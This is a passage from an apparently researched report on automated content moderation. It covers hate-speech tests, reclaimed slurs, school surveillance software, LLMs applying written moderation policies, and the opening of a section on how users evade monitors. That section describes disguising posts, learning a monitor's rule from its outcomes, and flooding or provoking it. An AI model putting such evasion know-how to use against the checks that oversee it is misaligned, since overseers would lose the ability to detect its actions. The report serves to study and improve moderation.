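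HateCheck tests for shortcuts more directly. Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee complained that systems remove posts by people who are "quoting someone, calling that person out". The researchers then wrote 3,728 short test cases covering 29 kinds of hateful and harmless language, and based each harmless case on a similar hateful one. Five trained annotators checked every case, and their agreement across the original set had a kappa of 0.93. The researchers dropped the few cases that caused disagreement, so errors on the rest can't be put down to unclear labels.

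The researchers tested four systems: two research classifiers, Google's Perspective API (which scores comments for toxicity), and SiftNinja, a commercial product. The table shows the share of sentences that each classified correctly.

| Kind of sentence | Correct label | Research classifiers | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hatred ("I hate [group]") | Hateful | 89% and 91% | 99% | 8% |
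| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 60% and 41% | 66% | 50% |
| Reclaimed slur | Harmless | 40% and 33% | 28% | 19% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Harmless | 13% and 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Criticism that quotes hate | Harmless | 27% and 33% | 16% | 80% |
| Praise ("I love [group]") | Harmless | 22% and 53% | 54% | 100% |
| Swearing without hate | Harmless | 99% and 100% | 98% | 100% |

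Perspective and the research classifiers flagged most sentences that quoted hate to condemn it, and nearly all sentences that negated it. But they made almost no errors on ordinary swearing, so they weren't reacting to rude words in general. SiftNinja did well on most of the harmless sentences only because it flagged very little. It missed 92% of the plainest hatred but flagged half of the hateful slurs and 81% of the reclaimed ones, roughly as a list of banned words would.

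Newer systems do much better on sentences like these. Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HateCheck*, argued that the original sentences were too simple, so they had an LLM write more varied ones and used another model to check them. Machlovi and colleagues report that leading moderation models averaged an F1 of 0.92 on this harder set. But on the ten human-labelled collections, OpenAI's moderation model scored 0.77 and Meta's Llama Guard 0.74. The drop is hard to interpret, because models can match some of the human labels by using the shortcut. The 0.92 may also overstate how well the models work. Machlovi and colleagues' own model did about as well after training on only 10% of the generated sentences, which made them suspect that the test is easy to master.

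### The same shortcut in working services

Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. One of them, Perspective, made opposite errors on different material. On HateXplain, a collection of short posts with a lot of explicit language, it flagged 42% of the harmless posts and missed 21% of the hateful ones. On ToxiGen, whose machine-written sentences mostly express prejudice without slurs, it flagged 1% of the harmless sentences but missed 75% of the hateful ones. Its AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful sentences.

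Moderation systems can also treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse. Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, half of which were harmless. It must therefore have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless sentences.

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, ran a more direct experiment on AutoMod, which filters live chat on the streaming site Twitch. They took 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the names of groups with slurs for the same groups. AutoMod then blocked all 110. Blocking them was correct because the comments were already hateful, but only the slurs can explain why AutoMod blocked them after the change.

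The researchers also had GPT-4o write harmless messages that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people. Twitch's guidelines allow potentially offensive words in an empowering context when the intent is clear, but AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the messages at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. GPT-4o built the messages around only 20 sensitive phrases, so these percentages don't measure how often AutoMod blocks innocent messages in ordinary chat, but they do show that a harmless context rarely kept these messages from being blocked. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful messages in the main test.

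Shukla and colleagues also tested whether the surrounding conversation affects AutoMod's decisions. AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful comments sent on their own, and the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones. But the harmless comments came from a dataset and weren't replies that might have changed what the hateful ones meant. A thread in which friends tease each other would be a better test.

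### Reclaimed slurs

Members of an insulted group reclaim a slur when they use it among themselves to express pride or friendship. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether LLMs and newer moderation systems can recognise this. It used 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (here the slur for gay men) and the b-word (the slur for women). At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, and the majority verdict served as the correct label. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed and the rest as derogatory.

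Four of the systems were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat. Another four were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. Perspective, an older system, served as a comparison.

None of the systems agreed well with the annotators. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, it was below zero for almost every system, and the best result was 0.04. Labelling every post "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only when a longer prompt defined the two uses.

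WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. Its developers designed it to judge what people ask chatbots to do, so this result is weak evidence of how well it does that job. But the result matters to platforms that reuse such systems for social media posts, which Chance and Chang say is increasingly common. LlamaGuard 3 largely put reclaimed and derogatory posts in the same category, "hate", although its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people. Omni-Moderation erred in the other direction on many derogatory posts containing the b-word, giving them a hate score close to zero.

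However, the annotators and the models were given slightly different questions. The annotators' question began "Suppose the author is in-group," but the models' basic prompt left this instruction out. A model that treated the author as an outsider could reasonably label a post derogatory and still be scored as wrong. The longer prompt told the models to assume an in-group author, which makes it the fairer test, but kappa still never rose above 0.30. LlamaGuard 3, WildGuard and Perspective could not receive the instruction.

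A platform faces a harder task than the annotators did. The annotators judged what a post would mean if its author belonged to the group. A monitor usually has to decide whether the author is a member, and the post may give no clue.

There are other reasons to treat the figures with caution. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small. Of the 300 posts, 141 came from DynaHate, a dataset that Shukla and colleagues describe as designed to fool hate classifiers, so the sample is probably harder than ordinary traffic. With 100 posts for each slur, an accuracy figure could easily be 10 percentage points too high or too low. The annotators did not always agree, so even a perfect reader could not be certain of matching every label. It is also unclear how Omni-Moderation produced the written labels and reasons that Chance and Chang report, because other researchers describe it as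 a classifier that returns only scores and yes-or-no categories.

The low agreement is therefore good evidence of how this generation of models handles difficult posts, but it does not show how the best models of late 2026 would do.

### Why definitions changed the reasons more than the verdicts

The longer prompt defined reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, and derogatory use as disparaging. These definitions were shorter than the full written policy that a platform's reviewers apply. With this prompt, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation recognised reclaimed posts better, while Llama 3 and WildChat did worse. The prompt introduced the definitions and the assumption about the author together, so the study can't separate their effects, and some of the improvement may have come from telling the models who was speaking.

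The models' written reasons changed much more consistently. Chance and Chang measured which words were most characteristic of the reasons for each verdict. Without the definitions, models explained friendly uses of the b-word with terms such as "affectionately" and "playful". With the definitions, "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride" dominated the reasons for all three slurs. The prompt's vocabulary also appeared in reasons for the opposite verdict. "Reclamatory", a word from the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a post containing the n-word was derogatory.

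Even with a definition of reclaimed use, a model needs clues about the speaker, the audience and their relationship to tell whether a particular post qualifies. If the post lacks those clues, or the model can't interpret them, it can still write a fluent explanation that merely asserts that the post does or does not express camaraderie. The order of the answer may also matter. The basic prompt asked for the label before the reasoning, and an LLM writes its answer in order, so the explanation came too late to affect the label, unlike in Meta's system, where the reasoning comes first.

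More instructions can make a model less accurate. Chance and Chang also asked the models to choose among eight contexts, such as quotation, sarcasm or discussion of the slur itself. The longer prompt defined all eight, and accuracy rose for most models, for example from 25% to 41% for Gemma 2. But WildChat's accuracy fell from 28% to 5%, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing, because it began to use only three of the categories.

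ShieldGemma seemed to benefit most from clearer instructions. It outputs only the probability that a post violates a written policy, without reasons, and the researchers counted a post as flagged when that probability exceeded 0.5. After they added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, the F1 score for identifying posts with such language rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

But the probabilities also fell for derogatory posts, by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. For the n-word, the two falls were almost equal, at 0.13 and 0.15. Lowering every score has the same effect as raising the threshold, so ShieldGemma also became more likely to miss real abuse. Most of the posts were reclaimed uses, and ShieldGemma had been flagging too many of them, so flagging fewer posts improved its results even where it was no better at telling the two uses apart.

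The choice of measure makes the gain look more impressive. A system that called every post reclaimed would find all the reclaimed posts, and 59% of its verdicts would be correct. Its F1 would be

2 × 0.59 × 1 / (0.59 + 1) = 0.74.

ShieldGemma's improved score of 0.64 is lower than that. It would have scored higher by flagging nothing.

Chance and Chang may go slightly too far in concluding that the added statement did not help ShieldGemma distinguish the two uses. The averages for the other two slurs suggest that the probability for the f-word fell much further for reclaimed posts than for derogatory ones. The statement may have helped with that word, although 100 posts are too few to be sure.

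### Slurs in positive sentences

When a compliment contains a slur, some moderation systems classify it by the slur and others by the compliment. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) of the University of Pennsylvania compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences, which they generated by combining the names of 125 groups with set phrases. Most of the sentences were hateful, but 318,750 were positive and 60,000 were neutral.

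Some of the positive sentences had the form "All [slur] are great people". Fasching and Lelkes count these as implicit hate, so by their standard a high score is not a false alarm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored sentences with racial slurs, especially slurs against Black people, between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation system scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. OpenAI's system appeared to flag only sentences scoring above about 0.40, so it would have allowed these. Whether such a post stays online could depend on which company's model a platform uses.

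A system that reacts to the slur will flag a member of the group who is expressing pride, while one that reacts to the friendly tone will miss an outsider's insult presented as praise. Systems can rely too much on tone, just as they can on slurs. OpenAI's system gave positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan scores of about 0.02 and 0.03, while Mistral's moderation system scored them above 0.99. Fasching and Lelkes list Mistral's scores as false positives, although many platforms would want to remove praise of the Klan.

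For positive sentences without slurs, average scores were below 0.02 for most systems and about 0.1 for Mistral's system and Perspective. Most of the systems therefore no longer react to a group's name alone as HateCheck's research classifiers did. But their scores for hostile sentences varied widely. When the target was "woke people", the average ranged from 0.42 for OpenAI's moderation system to 0.94 for Mistral's.

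The sentences came from templates, so they had no author, audience or earlier conversation. The study therefore measures how much the systems disagree, but not which is closest to human judgement. Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems' results with people's perceptions, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

### Monitoring students' messages

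Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they may hurt themselves or others. A false alarm from this software can have much worse consequences than the removal of a post.

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes what happened to a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she is not. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle's software raised an alert, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her mother, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

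Her mother blamed software that picks up words without looking at context. Earlier messages in the same chat would have made the joke easier to recognise. But the software was not solely responsible. A 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended, which is to find early warning signs before a problem reaches the police.

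The companies keep their false-alarm rates confidential, but the Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 set off by homework. One former student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Gaggle also flagged photographs from a photography class as nudity and automatically deleted them from students' online storage. Students who had kept copies showed that the alarm was false.

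A precision of slightly more than one-third is high for a monitor that looks for rare events. In the worked example with 100,000 posts, it was 7%. School officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and one board member defended it as a trade-off for the greater good. The records contain only alerts, so we cannot tell from them how many students in danger the software missed. They also depend on the officials' judgement of which concerns were real. In Tennessee, the authorities treated the girl's joke as a genuine threat, so a similar count might not have recorded it as a false alarm.

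### Languages other than English

Shortcuts are harder to correct in languages for which companies have little reliable training data. Hartmann and colleagues note that studies of moderation in languages other than English are much less common and often find worse performance.

The best-known figure is for Arabic. York and McSherry (2026) write in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. They cite internal Meta documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. EFF elsewhere attributes the figure to a 2020 review of moderation in the Middle East and North Africa, and says the algorithms "incorrectly flag posts 77 percent of the time".

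Neither description makes clear what the 77% is a share of. It is probably the share of flagged posts that were harmless, which would mean a precision of 23%. It is unlikely to be a share of all nonviolent Arabic posts, because Meta would then have been deleting most of the ordinary Arabic on its platforms. Terrorist content is rare, so an English classifier might have similarly low precision. The Arabic system clearly made many mistakes, but without a matching figure for English, we can't tell how many were due to the language.

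There is better evidence for one cause, poorly labelled training data. York and McSherry cite a 2025 report in which the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, found inconsistent, biased and inaccurate labels in data for languages and dialects such as Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. According to the report, this was partly because companies had hired too few annotators who speak the languages, and partly because the languages keep changing. A classifier trained on such labels cannot learn when a word is an insult and when it is a joke.

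## How well do the newest models apply a written moderation policy?

In moderation by prompt, a platform gives its written policy to a general model and asks it to judge each post. This makes the rules easy to change, but the model must interpret every vague phrase itself. Bluesky's definition of a rude post, for example, includes "disrespectful comments, without constructive purpose". Swearing at a politician over a vote might or might not have a constructive purpose. A moderator who is unsure can ask a colleague or check how the team handled a similar post, but the model has only the prompt and what it learned in training.

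A model may also fail to follow a platform's rule if the rule permits something that the model's developer restricts. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that models rank the developer's instructions above those of its customers.

### ModerationBench

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested moderation by prompt on 4,000 Bluesky posts from 2025. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, has four sets of 1,000 posts:

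- random posts
- posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful
- unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones
- posts from verified organisations, such as news media and universities

Two of the researchers independently judged whether each post was safe or unsafe under Bluesky's label definitions, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by kappa, was 0.813. They judged as unsafe 2.7% of the random posts, 84% of the labelled posts, 35% of the lookalikes and none of the organisations' posts. "Unsafe" often means only that a post needs a warning label, since Bluesky permits adult content that carries one.

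The table shows results on random posts for four systems. Each model had the full policy in its prompt. The versions tested were Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, both since superseded, and Gemma 4, which anyone can download.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unsafe posts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 16 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 16 | 22 |
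| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 14 | 31 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 3 | 0 |

These scores are based on very few posts. A share of 2.7% would be 27 posts out of 1,000, but the recall figures fit a total of 24. The last two columns give the whole numbers that reproduce the published scores if 24 posts were unsafe.

With so few cases, Gemini's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 82%, and that of Bluesky's system from 4% to 31%. Gemini's recall is therefore probably higher than Bluesky's, but it caught only two more violating posts than GPT-5.6. The difference in false alarms between these two models, 13 against 31, is less likely to be due to chance. Bluesky's perfect precision is based on only three flagged posts.

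The labels add further uncertainty. The two researchers at first disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than the number they finally judged unsafe. Neither was a professional moderator, and they judged each post without seeing the conversation around it, so they could have mistaken banter for abuse. Labeling a few posts differently would noticeably change the scores.

Bluesky's recall is low partly because of how it assigns labels. A commercial classifier scores images, and fixed rules turn those scores into labels. For example, an image gets the self-harm label only if it scores at least 0.96, so an image just below that gets no label. Moderators assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats by hand, so an insult stays unlabeled if no moderator reads it.

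Even Gemini would make many errors across a whole platform. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts over ten months, or about 3.7 million a day. At the rates in the table, Gemini would correctly flag about 60,000 posts a day and wrongly flag nearly 50,000.

High scores on the other sets are less informative because more of the posts were unsafe. On the posts that Bluesky had already labelled, all four of the main models reached an F1 of 0.92, but flagging every post would have scored 0.91. On the lookalikes, Gemini reached 0.83, compared with 0.51 for flagging everything. The lookalikes were harder to judge, and Gemini wrongly flagged about 11% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.3% of the harmless random posts. Its precision was still higher on the lookalikes, at 0.80, because a larger share of them were unsafe.

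### What more detailed rules changed

Majumdar and colleagues tried several versions of the prompt. The shortest contained only a one-sentence definition of each label. Longer versions added Bluesky's community guidelines (which explain the purpose of moderation), detailed rules on what each label covers, or both. Under one of these rules, crude language does not count as rude if the writer aims it at a situation rather than a person.

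The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%, mainly by preventing false alarms. They changed few verdicts. Gemma 4, for example, gave the same verdict on 95% of the random posts whichever version it received. Because only 24 posts in the set are unsafe, changing the verdict on 1% or 2% of the posts can greatly affect precision.

Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its moderators use, so the researchers had Claude draft the detailed rules from the image classifier's documentation, with phrases from Bluesky's transparency report. The results show that detailed rules help, but not how well a model would apply Bluesky's own. The labelling guide the researchers wrote for themselves covered figurative threats and political criticism, and the detailed rules made exceptions for both, so some of the improvement may have come from the rules matching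 the labellers' interpretation.

The researchers also tried replacing the rules and guidelines with examples of past decisions. With ten typical posts for each label, Gemini scored 0.59, almost the same as with the full written policy. Across ten models, the average false-alarm rate was 14% with typical examples, but rose to 29% when the examples were the labelled posts most similar to the one under review. Many of the extra false alarms were for rudeness.

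Long sets of examples also cost more and led to blocked requests. Running GPT-5.6 on the whole benchmark cost about $2,000 with typical examples, compared with $63 with the full policy. When the prompts contained examples, a filter on Google's service blocked 11.4% of the requests about posts that Bluesky had labelled, before Gemini could judge them. A moderation service is especially likely to trigger such a filter because it has to send the model the material the filter is meant to stop.

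### Why specialised safety models did worse

Llama Guard 4 is a version of Llama 4 that Meta trained further to detect unsafe requests and answers in chatbot conversations, using a fixed list of hazards. On random Bluesky posts, it scored an F1 of 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Ordinary Llama 4 scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy.

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed list made Llama Guard harder to steer. Its errors support this. With its own list, Llama Guard flagged 15% of the posts from organisations, none of which the researchers had judged unsafe. Switching to Bluesky's policy cut that to 4%, so the prompt had some effect. But the model still often passed targeted insults and non-sexual nudity, although Bluesky's policy has a label for each.

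Shieldstral, a newer safety model designed to accept any policy, had a different problem. It caught 23 of the 24 unsafe random posts, but it flagged 34% of all the posts. This may be partly because the researchers asked it ten questions about each post, one for each type of harm, and flagged the post if any score reached 0.5. Each harmless post therefore had ten chances to be wrongly flagged, and a higher threshold might have worked better. Shieldstral also has only 3 billion parameters, while the general model it was compared with has 24 billion, so specialised training may not explain the whole gap between them.

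### The rules that models cited when they disagreed

Majumdar and colleagues asked two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, to quote the parts of the policy that supported their verdicts. The policy contained 177 rules, 40% of which neither model ever cited. The models tended to cite similar rules when they reached the same verdict and different rules when they disagreed.

When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe, Gemma 4 usually cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 cited the exceptions to it. Their other disagreements followed a similar pattern. For example, one post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma 4 labeled it a threat, citing the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen 3.5 labeled it safe, citing the allowance for vigorous political debate.

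Two researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each dispute. Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.27, far below the 0.813 for the benchmark as a whole. When the models disagreed over whether a post was rude or safe, the researchers agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. The policy supports both readings of many such posts, so a more capable model could not settle them from the policy alone. The platform would have to say which rule takes priority.

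The citations are weaker evidence of how the models reached their verdicts, because the researchers asked for them afterwards. A model can quote a suitable rule that didn't influence its decision. Chance and Chang similarly found that, for reclaimed slurs, definitions changed the reasons more than the verdicts.

### When the criteria change

A model that applies a written policy should change its verdict on a text when a change in the policy requires it. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* by giving models the same text under different criteria. Under one criterion, a text was unsafe if its author expressed harmful intent, and under another, it was unsafe if it contained usable instructions for causing harm.

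The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" is unsafe under the first criterion but safe under the second, because it asks for instructions without providing any. Llama 3.1 called it unsafe under both. The researchers collected cases in which the two criteria required opposite verdicts, and counted a success only if a model got both right. Across four collections of text, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 17% to 53% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 7% to 47%. Random guessing would succeed in 25%, and a model that ignored the criterion and gave the same verdict both times would never succeed.

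Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models often merge intent and instructions into a single judgement. That fits the results on a collection from OpenAI better than those on a collection of online comments. On the OpenAI collection, GPT-5.2 recognised 90% of the texts with harmful intent but got both verdicts right in only 53% of the opposing cases. On the comments, it recognised only 33% of the texts with harmful intent and got both verdicts right in 29% of the opposing cases. Few of the comments seem to have contained instructions, so most of its failures there probably came from missing the intent.

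The labels treated as correct are also open to question. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, such as how strongly the author supported the act described, and fixed cut-offs turned the scores into labels. Five people checked 200 texts, and their majority verdict matched the labels in 82% to 98% of cases, depending on the criterion. But the tested models weren't given the cut-offs, so they could lose points just for being stricter or more lenient than the cut-offs.

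*GMP*, a benchmark that Dong, She and colleagues (2026) released in March, tests more than 20 models under rules for four imaginary services. One of these, a shopping site, forbids all insults in its reviews, while another, a live chat for esports, permits most. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules but 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that the models react to offensive words even when the rules permit them.

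Part of that drop would occur even if the model followed both sets of rules equally well. The esports rules forbid much less, so fewer posts violate them, and precision falls when violations are rarer. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the drop occurs because the model fails to follow the rules. In addition, a committee of three LLMs produced most of the labels, and people decided only the cases where all three disagreed.

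Letting a model reason before answering didn't reliably help with the changing rules. It raised DeepSeek-v3.1's average F1 from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average across six models by 0.03.

### Updating past decisions instead of the prompt

In *Case as Judge* (2026), Lu, Li and colleagues at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu studied a policy revision using 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women. Twenty expert moderators sorted the posts into four levels of risk. The revision added exceptions that changed the correct level for 10,000 of them.

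The CaseLaw system summarises a new post, keeps its most suspicious phrases and finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of past decisions. The risk level of each past post that is similar enough then counts as a vote. When the policy changes, people update the decisions in the library without changing the models.

| Method | Average recall before the revision | Average recall after the revision |
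|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B with the policy in its prompt | 50% | 46% |
| The same model, trained on labelled posts | 77% | 66% |
| CaseLaw | 84% | 83% |

Guessing would average 25%. The prompted model lost less accuracy than the trained one after the revision, but its accuracy was much lower to begin with. Lu and colleagues were testing their own system, and the model they prompted was mid-sized, so a leading model might do much better. CaseLaw could also draw on corrected past decisions, which the prompt didn't provide. If the revision affected all parts of the collection equally, someone had to correct about 8,000 of the 40,000 decisions in the library. The experiment shows that past decisions can convey what a written policy leaves out, but people still have to make those decisions.

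Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, found a similar benefit when they tested two fast models, Jev and Laya. These models read a policy in ordinary language but return a choice or a probability instead of a written answer. One test used HateModerate, a benchmark that sorts its examples under 41 rules from Facebook's hate speech policy. With the rules alone, Jev flagged 98% of the violating sentences but picked the correct rule for only 28%. Adding the five most similar past decisions raised that 28% to 54%. Laya improved much less on this test and got worse on others.

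The mix of examples is a likely reason why similar examples helped here but caused false alarms in ModerationBench, since a model probably needs to see examples of harmless banter to recognise it. Majumdar and colleagues supplied ten posts for each harmful label but only ten safe posts, all from organisations. Jev received the nearest past cases whatever their verdict, and CaseLaw's library also contained safe posts on the same subject.

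The newest models still have difficulty applying Reddit's community rules. Mazzoni and Failla report a test in which half the comments broke a rule and the model had to name the rule or say that none applied. Always answering "none" would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored between 54% and 58%. Jev scored 48% when given only the rules and 54% when also given past decisions.

Jev did much better when the researchers reran ModerationBench with captions in place of images, reaching an AUC of 0.94. But they combined all four sets, so about 30% of the posts were unsafe, and many of the safe ones were routine posts from organisations. That result is a poor guide to how many false alarms Jev would raise on ordinary traffic.

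### The optimistic and sceptical readings

The comparison between Gemini and Bluesky's own system supports an optimistic reading. Gemini, a general model with no training for the task, found about five times as many unsafe posts and cost about one cent a post. Gemma 4, which a platform can run itself, found just as many and judged 49 posts a minute on a single chip. About 50 such chips could process all of Bluesky's posts at that speed. The models that struggled with changed criteria are older than those in ModerationBench, and their successors may follow instructions better.

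The best model still missed a third of the unsafe random posts, and nearly half of its alarms were false. Models also did poorly when the criteria were changed, and adapting to such changes is the ability that is supposed to make prompts better than retraining. A model can score well on an ordinary benchmark if the policy matches what it already treats as harmful, so a platform can tell whether the model follows the policy only when the two differ.

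For now, the evidence supports using prompted models to find posts that a moderation service like Bluesky's misses, as long as a person checks what they flag. Before letting the models enforce an unusual rule automatically, a platform would at least need to test them on posts that the rule allows but most people would consider harmful, or the reverse.

Neumann and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, which higher scores alone would not resolve. Words mean different things in different communities, and their meanings change. A model learns from text written in the past, so it relies on past usage when it interprets a rule for a present community. Volunteer moderators take part in the community and notice when a word becomes an insult or a joke.

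This is an argument, not an experimental result, and current benchmarks hardly test it. ModerationBench's posts predate the release of Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, so they contain no slang newer than those models. A better test would compare a model's accuracy on posts written before and after its training, and would also measure its accuracy in communities with unusual habits of speech.

A moderator can add new information to a model's prompt, such as the definition of a new insult or last week's decisions, and the results from Xiaohongshu suggest that fresh decisions help a great deal. But somebody first has to notice that a word has taken on a new meaning. Neumann and colleagues warn that moderators who stop applying the rules will lose the knowledge they need to revise them. They therefore want models to assist human decisions, not replace them, partly because a model cannot take responsibility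 when a user appeals.

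## Why does deliberately misleading input work against a monitor?

Word meanings drift as a community talks, and users also change their words on purpose. Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014 in communities that promote eating disorders. After Instagram restricted some of their tags, users adopted altered spellings, which became more complex over time. A filter that looked accurate on the old tags would have missed the new spellings.

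According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), posts under the altered tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the wider community. The users in most distress may have been the most likely to adopt the new spellings, so this doesn't prove that the restrictions made anyone's distress worse.

Altered spelling is a form of disguise, which makes a harmful item look harmless so the monitor misses it. People can also mislead a monitor by provocation, which makes a harmless person or post trigger an alarm, or by flooding, which triggers so many alarms that reviewers run out of time.

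### Monitoring as a repeated game

A monitor's accuracy on last month's posts predicts its accuracy on next month's only if the posts are similar. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes how that similarity can break down when people know something about a classifier and benefit from changing its verdict. In the paper's model, a player called Jury chooses a classifier. A player called Contestant then alters his input, which takes some effort or money, to get the verdict he wants. Jury tries to give the verdict that the original input deserved.

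In content moderation, the contestant is someone who wants a harmful post to stay up. Suppose that success is worth *v* to the sender, and that replacing the post *x* with another version *x*′ costs *c*(*x*, *x*′) in effort or lost readers. The sender's best response is the version that maximises

*v* × P(*x*′ stays up) − *c*(*x*, *x*′).

In the bell-curve example from the first section, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate caught 75% of harmful posts. Suppose that senders find it worthwhile to lower a post's score by up to 1.5 standard deviations. The monitor then catches only the posts that started more than 1.5 standard deviations above the threshold, so recall drops to 20%. The operator can bring recall back to 75% by lowering the threshold by the same amount. But the monitor then flags about 20,400 harmless posts instead of 999, because the people who wrote them had no reason to disguise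 anything.

A monitor has to handle every kind of disguise, because a sender needs only one that works. If a monitor catches nine kinds 99% of the time and a tenth kind 40% of the time, its average recall across the ten kinds is 93%. Once senders discover the tenth kind and switch to it, recall falls to 40%.

Senders can learn about such gaps from the monitor's decisions. Each post that is removed or left up rules out some guesses about the rule. In principle, ten yes-or-no outcomes can distinguish up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible rules. Real outcomes are less informative because a person may have made the decision or the rule may have changed between posts.

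*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) shows that the defender's best choice in a game of this kind is a partly random classifier. The classifier assigns each input a probability of being flagged, so a sender whose post got through once cannot be sure that the same post will get through again. But the monitor may then treat identical posts differently, which a platform would find hard to justify to a user who appeals.

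Research on these games goes back to at least 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues modelled a classifier and an adversary as two players, according to *Adversarial classification* (2018). Many of the models assume that each side knows the other's aims and costs, which is rarely true in practice. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) partly drops this assumption by using a classifier that has no information about the senders' original inputs or their costs of altering them, and has to learn from how they react in each round. It is also doubtful that senders know the classifier. *Playing to Learn Better* (2020) considers it more realistic that an adversary would work out the rule through repeated contact. It adds that real adversaries may not choose the best response. Some are short-sighted, and others deliberately act slowly to mislead the defender.

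The models also limit how far a sender can alter an input. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) gives an algorithm whose number of mistakes grows at most in proportion to Δ ln|*H*|, where Δ is the largest number of alternative versions any sender can choose from and |*H*| is the number of rules under consideration. The guarantee therefore weakens as senders gain more ways to change their input.

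How often each side updates matters too. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), the side that updates less often in effect moves first, and the other side responds. A platform that retrains its monitor once a year gives senders a fixed rule to work around. If the platform updates faster than senders can adapt, it responds to them instead, and in some settings both sides end up better off.

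Finally, most of these models concern people who want a favourable verdict for themselves. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) gives the example of spammers, who want their emails delivered and don't want to damage the filter for its own sake. This motive fits disguise well, but not flooding or provocation, where the sender may gain because the monitor works badly for everyone.

### Coded vocabulary

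Recent language models can recognise many codes without a list of known terms. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 45% of which contained coded language. Two trained annotators had labelled every post independently, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.852. The researchers then added to the models' prompts a list of 11 general ways to hide a meaning, such as changing the spelling or substituting a symbol. They repeated the test on 800 Chinese reviews that another team had labelled. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for coded and ordinary posts.

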